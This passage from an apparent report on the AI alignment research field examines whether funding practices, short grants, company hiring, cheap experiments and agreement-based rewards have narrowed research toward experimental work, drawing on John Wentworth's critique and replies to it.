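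The number of new organisations is slightly better evidence of variety. The 2026 history lists 24 organisations founded in 2024 and seven in 2025. But many of them specialise in interpretability, evaluations or security, which are already well represented. LawZero is more unusual. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started it to build AI that can explain and predict the world but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

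### Rewards for visible progress

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field has narrowed badly, and blames the way it selects people. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks these researchers work on problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems matter for human survival.

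Wentworth imagines two new researchers. One studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when its reports are misleading, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. The other studies debate and soon has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether either researcher has made the world safer.

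Renewing grants based on results can change a field's composition quickly, even if no evaluator prefers experiments. Suppose 100 people start on hard theory and 100 on easier experiments, and each year funders renew whoever has results to show. If 50% of the theorists and 80% of the experimenters qualify each year, about 13 theorists and 51 experimenters remain after three years, and the experimenters' share has risen from half to 80%.

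The evaluators in this example reward outcomes rather than agreement, but the outcomes they can see are a poor guide to the ones they want. A single funder who never spoke to another evaluator would produce the same result. Removing rewards for agreement would therefore not fix the problem, but longer grants might, because the theorists would have more time before anyone asked for results.

One junior researcher said that short grants had kept them writing papers for longer than they should have, because they needed to show progress. Someone at MATS, a training programme, wanted to find funding that would let some participants explore for one or two years without worrying about the next six-month grant. These comments show that short grants put pressure on researchers, but not how much research that pressure has changed. A funder could find out by randomly assigning similar researchers grants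 of different lengths and comparing what they chose to study.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Many researchers notice a hard problem, see no way to start on it, and turn to an easier one, which they can always justify later. Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science students, and proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who are more likely to see how to start on the hard problems. Wentworth would also give these recruits a community largely separate from the existing field.

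The person from MATS disputed this account of recruitment. Only about 20% of participants in MATS's last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants, and student groups ranked much lower. MATS is only part of the field, but Wentworth had named it as one route by which newcomers enter it.

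Other critics questioned whether anyone can tell which problems are the hard ones. One pointed out that theorists give different lists of the core problems, so most of the lists must be at least partly wrong. Someone who refuses to be distracted may therefore spend years on an irrelevant problem. This critic thought persisting too long had done about as much harm as choosing easy problems. A later review on the same forum argued that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation, because researchers should prefer problems they can solve.

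Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued from the history of language models that work that seems to avoid the real problem can turn out to solve it. For years many experts dismissed larger neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and some of the most important papers got little attention at first. Gao gave interpretability as a possible example in alignment. Wentworth largely agreed, saying interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Since interpretability is one of the largest areas in Arb's review, the two disagree less about the field than the original essay suggests.

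A second, more favourable reviewer found the essay insightful but questioned its account of research. The reviewer thought people could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at "the problem". If so, a funder who supported only direct work on the hardest problems would narrow the field in another way. The restriction on technical grants in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, mentioned earlier, comes close to such a policy.

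### Companies and cheap experiments

AI companies can narrow the field by hiring from it. They need people who can make the next model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so many alignment researchers end up doing that work. Wentworth suspects that companies also favour convenient theories. In this account, an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer an adviser who thinks alignment is manageable to one who thinks the problem rules out racing ahead, and the whole company will then adopt a version of that adviser's view.

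If company hiring is the main cause, the field should look narrower in staff numbers than in grants or papers, and it does. Over 500 people work on iterative alignment, though the 74 agendas in Arb's review cover many subjects. Nonprofits have trouble competing for the same people. Resolution says it pays well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities but can't match the shares company staff receive. A philanthropic fund willing to support many kinds of research can't do much for an unusual agenda if the people who might have pursued it have taken company jobs.

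Experiments on current models have also become much easier. A student can download a model, test an idea in weeks and publish the result, while a theorist may need years, so experimental work should grow even where safety funders pay for little of it. The 2026 history records only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, although the number of papers rose almost tenfold in four years. That sum must be a large undercount, since it leaves out companies' own research and general grants to organisations that do interpretability. Even so, university and company researchers could produce many of those papers without a grant panel's approval.

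The same history gives some reason to doubt that funders have underfunded theory. Agent foundations received more grant money per paper than the average agenda. This comparison understates theorists' output, since they often publish on forums instead of in papers. But if evaluators' dislike of theory were the main reason for its decline, one would expect it to have received less money per paper.

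### Whether the field has learned what works

Many researchers think the field moved toward experiments because experiments worked better. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trial and error, often with crude methods, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way, so it is very sceptical of attempts to solve alignment with mathematical proofs. One critic of Wentworth went further, saying the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to test its ideas on real systems. The critic thought early arguments relied on loose analogies with evolution and on assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, that don't fit how people build AI.

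A defender of theory replied that simplifying assumptions are normal in every science. Machine-learning researchers, for example, prove theorems about networks of unlimited size, and nobody concludes that those theorems are useless. The defender added that anyone trying to predict what a superintelligent system will do soon falls back on the old analogies because there is nothing better.

If the field is learning, researchers should sometimes abandon popular experimental methods as well as old theories, and in at least one clear case they have. Sparse autoencoders are tools that split a model's internal activity into simpler pieces, which researchers hope to match with recognisable concepts. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these tools had done poorly on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. Yet sparse coding, the agenda built around them, produced 44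 papers and posts that year, the second-highest number of any agenda in the review. Other researchers may have had good reasons to continue, or may have been finishing existing projects.

The return of theory fits the learning explanation only if something has changed, and Resolution says it has, because AI systems can now help with proofs. That is plausible, but the explanation can then account for a shift in either direction, toward experiments when they worked better and back toward theory once AI could help with it. A test would have to examine when researchers dropped particular agendas and whether they did so because of a specific experimental result, rather than an institutional event such as MIRI's change of mission or the closure of an Oxford institute.

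### A shortage of unconventional proposals

Grantmakers often say they would fund more unusual work if they received good proposals for it. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of staff had limited its spending, but that it had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund when it looked for opportunities it was missing. Coefficient's staff have reported the same shortage of projects, as described earlier. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they closed an open call for proposals so that they had time to recruit people to fill the gaps.

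Evaluators judge which proposals are excellent, so if they tend to miss the merit in strange ideas, they will sincerely report a shortage of good ones. Manifund argues that networks, location and expertise limit what any grantmaker comes across. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are only perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide.

Proposals may also be scarce because researchers don't expect anyone to fund them. One forum commenter noted that no funder was asking for work that critics such as Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky would approve of, so researchers had little reason to propose it. The Corrigibility Research Fund's first round is a small test of this. More than 100 people applied with proposals on one neglected subject, and the fund rejected most of them, perhaps because the proposals were weak or perhaps because it had little money.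 Someone could send the rejected proposals to several evaluators with different views of alignment. If all of them found the proposals poor, that would suggest good proposals really are scarce.

### Whether agreement rewards played a part

A commenter replying to Wentworth came close to blaming agreement rewards. The commenter used the economist Robin Hanson's distinction between an outcome game and a consensus game, which roughly matches the distinction between outcome rewards and agreement rewards. The commenter thought alignment was especially prone to the consensus game because nobody has yet tested a method on a system much more capable than people.

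Formal rewards for agreement are too small to have driven the field's overall direction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators together have about $20 million. That is 4% of what the thirteen funders in Manifund's digest gave in 2025 and about 1% of what they expect to give in 2026. Coefficient, which gave most of the 2025 money, has no known formula that rewards agreement.

The rewards could still have made the speculators' own grants more conventional. The natural test is to compare Speculation Grants with grants from funders that don't reward agreement, but the published lists are barely enough to do this. Nearly every application the panels evaluate already has a Speculation Grant, so the panels and the speculators mostly choose the same projects.

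Comparing funders doesn't support the theory. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed small theoretical projects such as the Eisenstat Research Program, while Open Philanthropy had seemed to favour work on evaluations in 2024 even though it had no agreement reward. But this is weak evidence, because the two funders also differ in size, donors and procedure. For example, a single keen recommender can get a project funded at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which may offset any caution among its speculators.

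Evaluators can also follow each other's opinions without a formal reward. One reply to Wentworth suggested that when MIRI gave up on its own programme, many people concluded that all similar research was hopeless. If so, the pessimism of a respected organisation may have acted like the first refusal in an information cascade. Researchers who stopped for this reason had learned MIRI's opinion but had not seen the idea tested again.

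A better comparison would follow the same people under both kinds of reward. Some experts may make both Speculation Grants and grants through a fund with no agreement reward. Independent readers could rate how unusual each grant was without knowing which fund paid for it. If both funds showed these experts similar applications, and they consistently chose more conventional projects as speculators, the reward would be the likely reason.
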